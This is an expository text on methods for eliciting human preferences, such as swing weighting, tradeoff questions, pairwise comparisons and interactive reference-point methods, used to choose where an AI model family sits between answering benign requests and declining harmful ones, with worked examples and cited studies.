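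*Swing weighting* starts from an imaginary model with the worst score on every objective, which here answers 50% of benign requests and declines 60% of harmful ones. The analyst asks which objective the decision-maker would raise to its best level first. Suppose they choose to raise the share of harmful requests declined from 60% to 99%. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points. The analyst then asks how many points the other swing, from 50% to 98% of benign requests answered, is worth. If the decision-maker says 33, the weights are 33/133 for benign requests and 100/133 for harmful ones, again about 0.25 and 0.75.

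A *tradeoff question* asks the decision-maker to adjust one option until it is as good as another. Suppose one model answers 98% of benign requests and declines 60% of harmful ones, and another answers 50% of benign requests. What share of harmful requests must the second model decline to be as good as the first? If the answer is 73%, then with a linear value function, going from 60% to 73% is worth 13/39, or a third, of the full swing on harmful requests. The weight on benign requests is therefore a third of the weight on harmful ones, so the weights are again 0.25 and 0.75.

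### Weights without ranges

"Harmlessness counts three times as much as helpfulness" is an incomplete preference, because the model it selects depends on which other models are in the family. With all seven models and straight-line value functions, weights of 0.25 for helpfulness and 0.75 for harmlessness select E, which scores 0.849 to D's 0.833. If the developer removes G, the same weights select D, which scores 0.818 to E's 0.811.

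As with the knee rules, removing G shortens the range for benign requests from 48 points to 30, so each point of benign requests answered counts for more. One point of harmful requests declined is worth 3.7 points of benign requests answered when G is included and 2.4 when it is removed. The boundary between D and E, at 2.67, lies between these two rates.

To keep the same preference, the analyst multiplies each weight by the new range divided by the old one and rescales the results to sum to one:

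0.25 × 30/48 = 0.156 and 0.75 × 38/39 = 0.731, which rescale to about 0.18 and 0.82.

These weights select E again, by 0.851 to 0.833. A consistent person using swing weighting would make the correction without any arithmetic. If they gave 33 points to the swing from 50% to 98%, they would give about 21 to the shorter swing from 68% to 98%.

### How far people adjust

*The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) tested two methods and found that, under both, people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires when attribute ranges changed. Inferring the weights by regression produced a smaller error than asking people to judge the ratios directly.

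Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared direct rating, swing weighting and tradeoff questions. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, describes one of the tasks, about job offers. Salaries ran from $25,000 to $35,000, and vacation ran either from 10 to 20 days or from 5 to 25. When people rated importance directly, they gave vacation no more weight with the wider range than with the narrower one, though the wider range was twice as large.

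*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects results like these using a *range sensitivity index*, the observed change in w/(1 − w) divided by the change that the new range requires. An index of 1 is ideal, and 0 means no adjustment. The table applies Fischer's figures to the weight on harmful requests after the developer removes G.

| Method | Sensitivity index | New weight on harmful requests | Model selected |
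|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0 | 0.75 | D |
| Direct rating | 0.12 | 0.76 | D |
| Swing weighting | 0.62 | 0.80 | E |
| Tradeoff questions | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.80 to 0.81 | E |
| Full adjustment | 1 | 0.82 | E |

Other studies found less sensitivity than Fischer's better methods. Von Nitzsch and Weber's indices averaged 0.34 and ranged from 0.17 to 0.75. A 2005 study by Gedenk and Sattler found the same average, with a range from 0.07 to 0.73. Several of the other studies Monat lists found little or no adjustment, although one described sensitivity as relatively high.

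Even swing weighting's index of 0.62 is sometimes too low. In Monat's example, a buyer with an $8,000 price range in mind puts 70% of the weight on price, then chooses among three cars priced within $200 of each other. The cheapest has the worst fuel economy, performance and style. With an index of 0.62, the buyer's weights still favor the cheapest car, which scores 5.07 against 4.94 for the car that is best on the other three measures.

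One explanation is that people treat weights as statements of what they care about. Monat gives the example of bridges that all exceed a safety standard. An analyst would give safety little weight when choosing among them because they differ little in safety, but the people deciding may not want to call safety unimportant. A safety team choosing among E, F and G would have the same problem. These models decline 96% to 99% of harmful requests but answer anywhere from 80% to 50% of benign ones, so harmlessness should get much less weight than it would in a choice from the whole family.

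People neglect quantities in other safety judgments too. Baron reports an experiment on car safety devices in which people would pay only 20% more, on average, to cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000. He also cites Keeney, who calls neglecting ranges "the most common critical mistake".

### Fixing the scale instead

Monat proposes keeping people's importance weights but fixing the ends of each scale independently of the options. When choosing a car, for example, the decision-maker names a terrible price and an excellent one, which become 0 and 10. Three cars with nearly the same price then get nearly the same score for price.

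In an experiment with 42 students and staff, this method ranked the cars as Monat expected for every participant. Swing weighting with scales set by the options ranked one pair in the wrong order for 14% of participants, and for 23% in a similar test with televisions. The errors came mostly from people who had hardly lowered their weight on price. In the car experiment, where prices ranged over only $200, the median swing weight on price was 0.33 when the two methods disagreed and 0.11 when they agreed.

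Monat chose these cases because swing weighting was likely to do badly in them, and judged the answers against an expected ranking instead of people's own choices. The fixed ends of the scales also varied a lot. The price that people called terrible ranged from $22,000 to $60,000, so a weight of 0.3 means different things on different scales.

Still, fixing the ends of the scales is a good precaution for a tradeoff family. For example, a developer could set them at 50% and 100% for both objectives and ask for weights over exactly those ranges. Adding or removing G would then not affect the choice between D and E. Swing questions would work well here. If the question describes the same range as the scale, the range would not be counted twice, which is Monat's worry about using swing questions with fixed scales.

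### Starting points

People also adjust too little from the first number they see, an effect called *anchoring*. Sun and colleagues tested this in a 2025 experiment on midvalue splitting. The 320 participants imagined choosing an apartment by rent and commuting distance. For rents between €700 and €1,500, one group first considered €860 and €1,020 as possible midvalues, and another considered €1,340 and €1,180. Everyone then gave their own midvalue.

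With the range scaled from 0 to 1, the average midvalue for rent was 0.42 after the low suggestions and 0.49 after the high ones. For commuting distance, the averages were 0.40 and 0.45. Sun and colleagues describe the effect sizes, 0.59 and 0.42 standard deviations, as medium. In the earlier example, a shift of 0.07 would lower the answer of 91% to about 88%, and D would then beat E by 0.735 to 0.719 even if the other two answers stayed the same.

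Two helpful remedies were to make no suggestion and to suggest both a low and a high number. For rent, both produced average midvalues of 0.43 to 0.46, between those of the low and high groups, and the results did not differ significantly. The evidence is weaker for commuting distance, where the groups that saw both numbers averaged 0.39 and 0.40, no higher than the low group.

Making no suggestion is simpler but does not remove every error. Before giving midvalues, participants had adjusted three apartments until they liked them equally, which should have given each a total value of 0.5. In the group given no suggestion, the third apartment averaged 0.54, so the value functions did not quite fit people's earlier judgments.

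Weights may also depend on the starting number. SMART starts at 10 for the least important objective and works up, while swing weighting starts at 100 and works down. Someone might go from 10 to 30 under SMART but from 100 to 70 under swing weighting, because they stay fairly near the starting number each time. With all seven models, the SMART weights, 0.25 and 0.75, select E, and the swing weights, 0.41 and 0.59, select D.

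Rezaei and colleagues tested this with 146 students and graduates choosing how to travel across Tehran. Each participant used both methods and the best-worst method, which compares every objective with the most important one and with the least important one. Among the 84 people who ranked the same objectives first and last each time, the average weights were:

| Method | Most important objective | Least important objective |
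|---|---|---|
| Swing weighting | 0.367 | 0.119 |
| SMART | 0.425 | 0.065 |
| Best-worst | 0.555 | 0.061 |

Rezaei and colleagues conclude that the best-worst method is the least biased, but nobody knows the respondents' true weights, so a wider spread of weights doesn't prove that a method is more accurate. Respondents also answer different questions under each method, so anchoring may not explain the whole difference between SMART and swing weighting.

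In an earlier experiment, reported in *Anchoring bias in eliciting attribute weights and values in multi-attribute decision-making* (Rezaei, 2020), students used SMART and swing weighting to estimate quantities with known values, so their answers could be checked. With both methods, they gave too much weight to small quantities and too little to large ones. This supports the idea that both methods understate the weight of the most important objective, at least in an estimation task.

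In tradeoff questions, the choice of reference objective has a similar effect. In the 2026 experiment, Sun and colleagues asked 336 people about apartments with three attributes. When people compared the other attributes with the most important one, the average weights were 0.592, 0.272 and 0.135, in order of importance. When they compared the others with the least important one, the averages were 0.553, 0.331 and 0.116. One person's weight on the middle attribute changed by 0.66.

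Sun and colleagues recommend asking in both directions and fitting one set of weights to all the answers. The result was a compromise between the two sets, but such a fit would tend to produce a compromise whether or not the new weights were closer to people's real preferences. The remedy also needs at least three objectives, because with only helpfulness and harmlessness, both directions lead to the same question.

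### Splitting an objective

People tend to give part of an objective more weight when it is listed in more detail. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, gave people three objectives divided into three, four, five or six attributes. The more finely divided objectives received significantly more weight under several methods of eliciting weights. Methods that inferred weights from judgments of whole options were somewhat less affected.

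*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007) suggests that people start by dividing the weight equally among the objectives and then adjust too little. Suppose a decision-maker would weight benign and harmful requests equally, and so select D from the seven models. If the developer lists fraud, hacking and weapons as separate objectives, equal weights on all four objectives would give harmful requests a total of 0.75. The same decision-maker would select E if they barely adjusted those weights.

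Group averages may exaggerate the effect. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) shows that averaging across many people makes the weights more equal, so an average can suggest a bias that individuals do not have. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* reports that splitting can lower a weight as well as raise it, and suggests that people's answers mostly reflect how they rank the objectives, rather than how much more important one is than another.

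A developer can easily check for the problem by asking people for a weight on harmful requests as a whole and, separately, for a weight on each part. If the weights on the parts add up to more than the weight on the whole, the list of objectives has probably influenced the answers.

### Combining methods

No method resists every bias. Tradeoff questions are the most sensitive to attribute ranges, but Fischer found that they led people to put more weight on the most important attribute than direct rating or swing weighting did. Swing weighting is nearly as sensitive to ranges and easier to explain, but it starts from a high number, which can bias the answers. Direct rating is the easiest method but the least sensitive to ranges, so it is a poor choice unless the scales are fixed.

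Judging whole options may reduce splitting bias, but it introduces another problem. Baron found that how much people valued their time depended on the price of what they were buying. When 53 people said how much they would pay to avoid an hour's travel, the average was about $16 for a $90 CD player and $29 for a $270 television. An hour is worth the same in both cases, so people seem to have judged the cost as a proportion of the price.

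Using two methods and discussing the differences is probably better than trusting either alone. Baron reports that when researchers showed people inconsistencies in their health judgments and asked them to revise, nobody objected seriously and different measures agreed more closely. An analyst could calculate the exchange rate from both a swing question and a tradeoff question. If one gives a rate of 2, which selects model D, and the other gives 4, which selects model E, the decision-maker can compare those two models directly. Agreement within one session does not show that the answers would be the same a month later.

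### Whether laypeople can do it

These procedures are hard to follow without help. In Sun and colleagues' 2025 experiment, 404 people finished the questionnaire, but the researchers excluded 84 of them, about one in five, for giving midvalues outside the range or the same number three times.

Swing weighting did much worse in an online survey of Paris-region residents about future wastewater systems. Aubert, Esculier and Lienert (2020), in *Recommendations for online elicitation of swing weights from citizens in environmental decision-making*, report that only 12% of the 298 people who used it followed the instructions. The weights from people who followed the instructions differed significantly from the weights from those who didn't. Most participants were also uncertain about their answers. Another 357 people rated the objectives directly, and their weights differed from those of the people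 who had misused swing weighting.

The researchers blame part of the problem on the interface and recommend changes to it. The Swiss water research institute Eawag has since released software for eliciting weights that can add tradeoff questions and a consistency check after swing weighting, in an online survey or a facilitated session. A facilitated session is more realistic for a small team choosing an operating point, because someone can notice when a participant has ignored the ranges. An online survey reaches more people, but at the Paris compliance rate, only about 36 of 298 people would have weighed one swing against another as the method requires.

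## Learning preferences from comparisons between models

A decision-maker who cannot follow swing weighting may still be able to say which of two models they would rather use. An analyst can use a few such comparisons to work out which member of the family the decision-maker likes best, or which exchange rate between objectives would explain their choices. The decision-maker does not have to name a weight or a target score.

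### Binary search along the front

An analyst needs very few questions if preferences are *single-peaked* along the front, meaning that the decision-maker has one favourite and, on each side of it, likes models less the farther away they are. Conitzer (2014), in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*, finds the favourite by comparing neighbours. If the models are ordered A to G along the front, someone who prefers D to E cannot have E, F or G as a favourite, because E is closer than D to all three, so one answer rules out about half of the models.

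For the seven invented models, the analyst first asks the person to compare D with E. Someone who prefers D next compares B with C, then A with B if they choose B, or C with D if they choose C. Someone who prefers E next compares F with G and, if they choose F, compares E with F. For m models, the search takes at most log₂ m questions, rounded up. That is three questions for seven models and seven for an adjustable model with 100 settings. Ranking all seven models takes at most eight questions and is useful if the favourite later turns out to be unavailable.

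If the decision-maker's preferences follow a weighted sum, their favourite model also narrows their exchange rate to one of the bands worked out earlier. If the favourite is C, for example, the rate is between 0.3 and 1.

Conitzer considers single-peaked preferences quite reasonable for choices along a numerical scale, such as the size of a budget, but less so for elections in which voters care about several issues. Ranking models by a weighted sum of the objectives always gives single-peaked preferences on a front that bulges outward, as this one does, but a strict minimum may not. Suppose a decision-maker requires a model to decline 97% of harmful requests and prefers the more helpful of any two models that fail. Their favourite is F, but they prefer D to E, B to C and A to B, so the search ends at A, which declines only 60%. An analyst should therefore ask about minimums first and remove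 the models that miss them. The search also needs models that lie along a single line, so it does not extend to three or more objectives.

People also make mistakes. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, all three are right only 73% of the time (0.9³). Early mistakes do the most damage. If someone whose favourite is C wrongly chooses E over D and then answers the remaining questions correctly, they end up with E, whose response rate on benign requests is 13 percentage points lower. A mistake on the last question would only replace C with D.

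Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises the chance of three correct results to 92%, but takes up to nine questions. This works only if the mistakes are independent, and someone who remembers their first answer will probably repeat it.

### Allowing for mistakes

The *logistic choice model*, also called the Bradley–Terry model, treats mistakes as more likely when two options are close in value. If U(a) and U(b) are the utilities of two models to the decision-maker, the probability of choosing a is

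P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(a) − U(b))).

Two equally good models each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of three units raises the better model's chance to 95%. Developers commonly use the same formula to train reward models for RLHF.

The analyst starts with a probability for each utility function that the decision-maker might have. After each answer, the analyst multiplies each probability by the chance that someone with that utility function would have given that answer, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose utility is a weighted sum of the raw scores, and the weight on harmful requests is 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, each equally likely. The table shows how the probabilities change when the decision-maker chooses D over E and then C over D.

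| Weight on harmful requests | Best model | At the start | After D over E | After C over D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | C | 33% | 47% | 76% |
| 0.6 | D | 33% | 38% | 23% |
| 0.8 | E | 33% | 15% | 2% |

After these two answers, E still has a small probability, which later answers could raise again. A binary search would have permanently ruled out E after the same two answers.

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) presents UserAlign, which picks one response for a user from a pool of 20 or 40. It asks the user to compare pairs of responses, and gains speed by treating every answer as correct. Each answer eliminates all the weights that would have led to the opposite choice. The next question compares the current best guess with the response that could beat it by the largest margin under the remaining weights.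 The questions stop once no response could beat the best guess by more than a small margin. If the answers contradict each other and no weights remain, the method uses the weights that fit the answers best. It has no such protection against a wrong answer that is consistent with the others.

Another way to choose the next question is to pick the one whose answer would, on average, reduce the analyst's uncertainty most. At the start of the example, asking about A and G would reduce it three times as much as asking about D and E, because A and G differ so much that the formula predicts almost no mistakes. That prediction depends on the weighted sum holding at the extremes of the family, where it is least believable. Someone who finds both A and G unacceptable might answer almost at random. Asking only about models the decision-maker might choose is safer, even if those questions are less informative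 according to the formula.

The same caution applies to theoretical guarantees. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives an option-dependent limit on the number of answers needed, but it assumes that people choose as the logistic model predicts.

### Gaussian processes and ranked options

An analyst who doubts the weighted sum can use a *Gaussian process*, which estimates the utility of every point on the front and how uncertain each estimate is. It assumes only that similar models have similar utilities, so an answer about D also informs the estimates for C and E.

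In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) use this method to choose from a front. They pick the next option by its *expected improvement*, the average amount by which it would beat the current best, counting a loss as zero. An option can score well because its estimated utility is high or because little is known about it. They ask only about achievable options, since impossible ones could raise false hopes. Without asking the user, they also add comparisons in which each option beats the nadir point and loses to the ideal point, so that the estimates reflect that higher scores are better.

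Zintgraf and colleagues also tried ranking, where the user inserts each new option into an ordered list of all the options so far instead of comparing it only with the current winner. With simulated users and five objectives, ranking led to better choices than pairwise comparison, especially when answers were noisy.

The results with people were less clear. Fifty online workers chose among job offers that differed in salary, days working from home and length of probation. In one minute they answered about 15 pairwise questions or 8 to 10 ranking questions, and both methods led to about equally good offers. Most workers preferred ranking, although slightly more found ranking too much effort than pairwise comparison. The researchers gave the workers a set of preferences to act out, so the study tested whether people can use the interface but not whether it can be used to identify their own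 preferences.

In a trial with the city of Amsterdam, two traffic experts each used their own preferences to choose among 75 ways of controlling traffic in a busy area, scored on 11 objectives such as delays and queue lengths. The experts ended up with the same option when they ranked options, but with different ones when they compared pairs. At least one of them therefore chose differently under the two methods, and nobody knows which choice was better. If this happened with a tradeoff family, an analyst could show the decision-maker the two winning models side by side.

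### Inferring one person's reward weights

Research on personalised assistants applies the logistic model to choices between single responses. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write person i's reward for response y to prompt x as

rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ₁φ₁(x, y) + λᵢ₂φ₂(x, y) + … + λᵢⱼφⱼ(x, y).

The functions φ score qualities that matter to many people, such as formality or length, and the method learns them from a large set of choices by different users. For a new user, only the weights λ are unknown. To estimate them, the method has the user compare the pair of responses for which the remaining uncertainty about λ makes the user's choice hardest to predict. In one test, 15 comparisons chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

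Shenfeld and colleagues then tested the method with 28 volunteers, who each made 30 choices. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, volunteers chose between GPT-4o's default response and a version adjusted to those weights, without knowing that the purpose had changed. They chose the adjusted version 67% of the time, with a 95% margin of error of about 10 points. The weights therefore seem to have carried over to new prompts in the same session. But volunteers never saw a version adjusted the same way for everyone, which might have done as well if most of them shared a preference, such as for shorter answers.

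In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed the same kind of model. They tested it on 500 simulated users, who each liked or disliked 13 features of a text. After ten ranked examples from a user, the model predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, both since superseded, did no better than chance when given the same examples in a prompt. The training data had to record who made each choice, because adapting the weights to each user brought no improvement when the researchers learned the features without that information.

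In a tradeoff family, the objectives take the place of these learned features. With two objectives, the analyst has only one weight to estimate, so a few answers should be enough. But the decision-maker may care about something the objectives leave out. If they reject E because its refusals sound preachy, the analyst would mistakenly infer that they care little about harm.

A choice between two options does not reveal which of their many differences mattered. To address this, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, used a language model to name ten dimensions that might drive choices in a given domain, such as privacy and respect for tradition in moral dilemmas, and estimated weights on those alone. In two experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 choosing films, each person made 20 choices. Among participants who only made choices,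 the named dimensions predicted choices better than ten random dimensions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

After each choice, other participants also saw plain-language statements of what the method had inferred about them, and could keep or remove each one. This raised accuracy by another 4.5 points for dilemmas. It did not improve accuracy for films, yet participants still preferred the resulting summaries of their tastes. A decision-maker's approval of a statement like "you would give up two points of helpfulness for one of safety" is therefore weak evidence that the rate is right. A better test is whether the rate predicts choices the person has not yet made.

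### Metric elicitation: a study with ten people

One study applied that test to a choice much like setting a refusal boundary. It used a method called *metric elicitation*, which Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, developed for classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability p that a patient has cancer and flags the patient if p reaches a threshold. Write TP for the share of all patients whom it correctly flags and TN for the share whom it correctly clears. The decision-maker's utility is

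a · TN + (1 − a) · TP,

where a is an unknown weight between 0 and 1. Flagging a patient earns (1 − a)p on average and clearing them earns a(1 − p), so flagging is better when p is at least a. The best threshold therefore equals the weight, and someone who finds their favourite threshold has revealed how much each error matters to them. One missed cancer is as bad as (1 − a)/a false alarms. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that a binary search finds a with a number of questions that grows only logarithmically with the precision required.

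*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) reports the first user study of the method, with ten participants aged 25 to 28, half of whom said they knew nothing about machine learning. The researchers trained a breast cancer classifier on half of 699 cases and measured its errors on the other half at many thresholds. Participants saw the results for two thresholds side by side, as counts per 100 patients in a flow chart and a bar chart, and chose the system they would want their doctor to use.

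Each round of the search compared five evenly spaced thresholds in four pairs and then kept half of the range. Five rounds narrowed the range from 1 to about 0.03. Participants then made fifteen more choices between random pairs, without knowing that the search had ended. The researchers counted how often the estimated weight predicted these choices.

| Participants | Estimated a | False alarms as bad as one missed cancer | Choices predicted (%) |
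|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.031 | 31 | 87, 100 |
| Three | 0.125 | 7 | 87, 93, 93 |
| Three | 0.141 | 6.1 | 87, 100, 100 |
| One | 0.328 | 2.0 | 73 |
| One | 0.359 | 1.8 | 87 |

Agreement ranged from 73% to 100% and averaged about 91%. In later interviews, all ten participants said that a missed cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse. They also agreed that comparing two systems was easier than putting a number on how bad each error is. Ali and colleagues reasonably take this as support for the method, but people with no definite ratio in mind would have answered the same way.

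The 91% is hard to interpret without a baseline, as Ali and colleagues acknowledge. Some random pairs probably contained one system that nearly anyone would choose. Six of the ten participants also ended up with almost the same weight, so a single ratio of 6 or 7 for everybody might have predicted their choices nearly as well. The researchers suggest using people's direct guesses of the ratio as the baseline.

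The search is also less precise than it looks in the table when the weight is small. For the two participants at 0.031, the final range ran from about 0.016 to 0.047, so one missed cancer could be as bad as anything from 20 to 63 false alarms. That threefold difference matters to a developer choosing between D and E.

The ten participants answered fairly consistently, but they made all their choices in one video call, and the researchers did not repeat the questions later. The study cannot show whether the participants would have reached the same ratio a month later, or if a real patient's treatment had depended on it.

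### Showing scores or sample outputs

Ali and colleagues showed their participants only numbers, and whether those numbers are counts or percentages may influence the answers. The choice between C and D looks like an even trade in percentages, but if 2% of requests are harmful, D adds 49 needless refusals for each harmful answer it prevents. A decision-maker should see both counts and percentages. Ali and colleagues' participants asked for percentages in addition to counts, and for a description of what each kind of error would mean for patients.

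Sample outputs show the severity of errors, which scores of either kind hide, and the tone of the responses, but they don't show how often each kind of response occurs. Suppose D declines every harmful request that C declines. The two models then differ on only 5% of harmful requests, and someone who reads their responses to 20 random harmful requests has a 36% chance of seeing none on which they differ. Showing only the requests on which they differ would save reading time but make the models seem less alike than they are.

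In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) combine the two by attaching a percentage to each example. In one of their illustrations, driving to the airport takes 40 minutes 90% of the time and three hours the other 10%, while the subway always takes an hour. They prove that for k objectives, k + 1 weighted examples are enough to match a system's average score on every objective. With two objectives, a decision-maker would need to read at most three conversations for each model.

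Three conversations can match a model's averages and still omit a disastrous answer that occurs once in 10,000. The omission does not matter if utility is a weighted sum of the averages, as Shao and colleagues assume, but a safety team usually cares about rare disasters beyond their effect on the averages. An analyst should show the worst known responses separately, with an estimate of how often they occur.

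Shao and colleagues' method lets people call two options indistinguishable, which is useful because forcing a choice would record a guess as a preference. If someone cannot tell C from D, their exchange rate is probably close to 1, and either model would suit them.

### Single responses and whole models

Most preference data consists of choices between single responses, and these do not always reveal which model a person would want. Shao and colleagues imagine one system that produces good or bad results at random and another whose results are always mediocre. If good and bad results are equally likely, each system wins half of the comparisons. But a person's preference between the systems depends on how bad the bad results are, which the number of wins does not show.

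The logistic model only partly solves this problem. It infers the size of a difference from how consistently people choose, which works for small differences but not for very large ones. Nearly everyone would choose a polite refusal over either an insult or instructions for a nerve agent, so the two gaps would look about the same size without an enormous number of answers. This is a serious weakness for a safety tradeoff, in which a few terrible responses may matter more than all the others.

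Some qualities of a model also can't be seen in any one response. A reader might find each of F's refusals defensible and still reject a model that refuses 32% of benign requests. Someone judging a response about picking locks will probably imagine one person asking, but the model gives similar answers to everyone who asks, including burglars.

*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence from a small experiment in which 14 people planned things like gifts and holidays with a chatbot. The chatbot had one adjustable setting, for example from budget to luxury. In one version, users moved a slider. In another, they chose between two responses produced at different settings, and the setting moved toward the one they preferred. After two or three rounds, the setting stayed fixed. One participant ended up at −75 on a scale from −100 (budget) to 100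 (luxury) and then had to ask repeatedly for more expensive options.

Across participants, the setting found by comparisons had almost no correlation (0.04) with the chatbot's later responses, compared with 0.54 for the slider. Those responses still matched the tastes that people had stated beforehand (a correlation of 0.59), probably because users corrected the chatbot by typing what they wanted. A developer who set a refusal boundary by comparisons could not rely on users to correct it, since people who ask for harmful answers and get them have no reason to complain. There were too few rounds and participants to conclude much about longer searches.

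Models can be compared by how they perform in use instead of by isolated responses. Hiranandani and colleagues point to A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares how they respond. Each user sees only one version, but the results reflect how each version performs over many requests. For a language model, this would work well for tone, length and needless refusals, but badly for harmful answers, because those often hurt people other than the users whose reactions the company measures.

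## Searching the front step by step with a decision-maker

An interactive method lets the decision-maker guide the search, whereas with comparison questions the analyst decides which models to show. The decision-maker names the scores they would like, or says which scores should rise and which may fall, then looks at the models the method returns and revises the request.

*Interactive Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization Methods* (Miettinen, Hakanen and Podkopaev, 2016) divides such a search into two phases. In the *learning phase*, the decision-maker explores the front to learn which combinations of scores are possible, and may change their mind about what they want. In the *decision phase*, they concentrate on the region they liked best and pick one point from it. For example, someone might start by asking for a model that answers 95% of benign requests and declines 95% of harmful ones.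 After finding that none of the seven invented models does both, they might decide to look more closely at only C and D.

If preferences can change during the search, an algorithm has no fixed target to reach. Miettinen and colleagues therefore care less about mathematical convergence than about "psychological convergence", the decision-maker's growing conviction about what is possible and what they prefer. They also list three ways a search can end: the person finds a desirable solution, gets tired, or reaches a stopping rule in the algorithm. An observer may not be able to tell whether the person stopped because they were satisfied or because they were tired.

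### Reference points

The *reference point method*, which Andrzej Wierzbicki published in 1980, asks for a desired score on each objective. Write qᵢ for the desired score on objective i. The method returns the model m with the smallest value of

maxᵢ [wᵢ(qᵢ − fᵢ(m))] + ρ · [w₁(q₁ − f₁(m)) + … + wₖ(qₖ − fₖ(m))].

If each wᵢ is one divided by the range of objective i, then wᵢ(qᵢ − fᵢ(m)) is a normalized shortfall, and the first term is the largest of these shortfalls. The number ρ is positive but small, so the second term mostly breaks ties. For instance, D dominates a model at (88, 91), but both would have the same largest shortfall from (95, 95), so the second term is needed to rank D higher.

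The table gives the largest shortfall for the four models in the middle of the family, first for a target of (95, 95) and then for (95, 90).

| Model | Scores | Shortfall from (95, 95) | Shortfall from (95, 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 96, 78 | 0.436 | 0.308 |
| C | 93, 88 | 0.179 | **0.051** |
| D | 88, 93 | **0.146** | 0.146 |
| E | 80, 96 | 0.313 | 0.313 |

With the first target, the method returns D. If the decision-maker thinks D refuses too many benign requests and lowers the second target to 90, the method returns C.

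This method is the Chebyshev rule with the decision-maker's own target in place of the ideal point, so it too can return the extra model at (90, 90). If no model meets the target, the method still returns the nearest one, whereas minimums that no model meets leave nothing to return. If the target is too modest, the method returns a model that exceeds it. For example, both C and D beat a target of (85, 85), and the method picks C because its smaller normalized surplus is 0.077, against 0.063 for D.

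The method shares one weakness with the knee rules. Removing G changes the ranges, so a target of (95, 95) returns C instead of D.

In each round, the decision-maker also sees one extra solution per objective. The method finds these by lowering one target at a time by the distance between the reference point and the solution it returned. For (95, 95) and D, that distance is 7.3 points, so the extra reference points are (87.7, 95) and (95, 87.7). The first returns D again and the second returns C, so the decision-maker learns about C without asking for it. The spread of alternatives narrows as the reference point becomes more realistic, which suits the two phases well.

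The decision-maker gets no guidance on where to set the next target. Miettinen and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not help people find more satisfactory solutions. But they report that GUESS, a similar and even simpler method, did surprisingly well in comparisons with other methods, perhaps because people like to feel in control.

### NIMBUS

NIMBUS asks the decision-maker to react to a current solution instead of setting targets from nothing. They put each objective into one of five classes, according to whether its score

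- should improve as far as possible,
- should improve up to a stated level,
- is fine as it is,
- may get worse, down to a stated limit, or
- may change freely.

At least one objective must go into the first two classes and at least one into the last two, which reminds people that every move along the front makes at least one objective worse.

Suppose the current model is D. The decision-maker wants the share of benign requests answered to rise to 92% and will let the share of harmful requests declined fall to 85%. C is the only other model that declines at least 85% of harmful requests and answers at least as many benign requests as D, so NIMBUS returns C.

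NIMBUS can return up to four solutions to one request, because it applies four formulas. One obeys the limits strictly, while the others turn the decision-maker's answers into a reference point and measure the distance to it in different ways. In this case all four return C, but they disagree if the decision-maker sets the limit at 90%. The strict formula then returns D unchanged, because no other model qualifies, while the other three return C, which misses the limit by two points. Comparing C and D shows the decision-maker what they would gain from a slightly looser limit.

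People can also ask for solutions between any two they have seen, save the ones they like and go back to an earlier one. Going back is important because it lets them correct early mistakes. In the Chebyshev method, which Miettinen and colleagues also describe, the decision-maker repeatedly picks the best of several solutions and the algorithm narrows the range of weights around each pick. It cannot restore the ranges it has discarded, so an early mistake limits every later choice, as in a binary search.

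### Starting from a poor point

The NAUTILUS methods start from the nadir point, a combination of scores that nobody would want. They draw on findings from psychology that losses affect people more strongly than equal gains and that people tend to stay near their starting point, the same anchoring that affects the weights they choose. Someone who starts from a good solution on the front has to give something up at every move, so they may stop too soon. If they start from the nadir point, every score can improve at every step.

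Ruiz, Sindhya and colleagues (2015), in *E-NAUTILUS*, adapted the idea to a set of solutions that already exists. The decision-maker chooses how many rounds to take and how many options to see in each. The algorithm divides the solutions into that many groups and picks a representative r of each. If t rounds remain, counting the current one, and z is the current point, the option for that representative is

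((t − 1)/t) · z + (1/t) · r.

With two rounds, each option in the first round lies halfway between the nadir point, here (50, 60), and a representative. If the representatives are C and F, the decision-maker chooses between (71.5, 74) and (59, 79), which both improve on the nadir point in both scores. The first option leaves B, C, D and E within reach, since each scores at least as well as that option on both objectives. The second leaves C, D, E and F. For each option, the decision-maker sees the best score still reachable on each objective and the distance to the front. In the second round, they choose among real models.

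The developers call this a search without trading off, which is true only of each step compared with the one before it. Choosing between the two options is still a tradeoff, because the first is 12.5 points better on benign requests and 5 points worse on harmful ones. Choosing the first also rules out F, although the decision-maker can step back. The method may make this loss less painful, but it can also make the loss easier to overlook, so the display of what remains reachable is essential.

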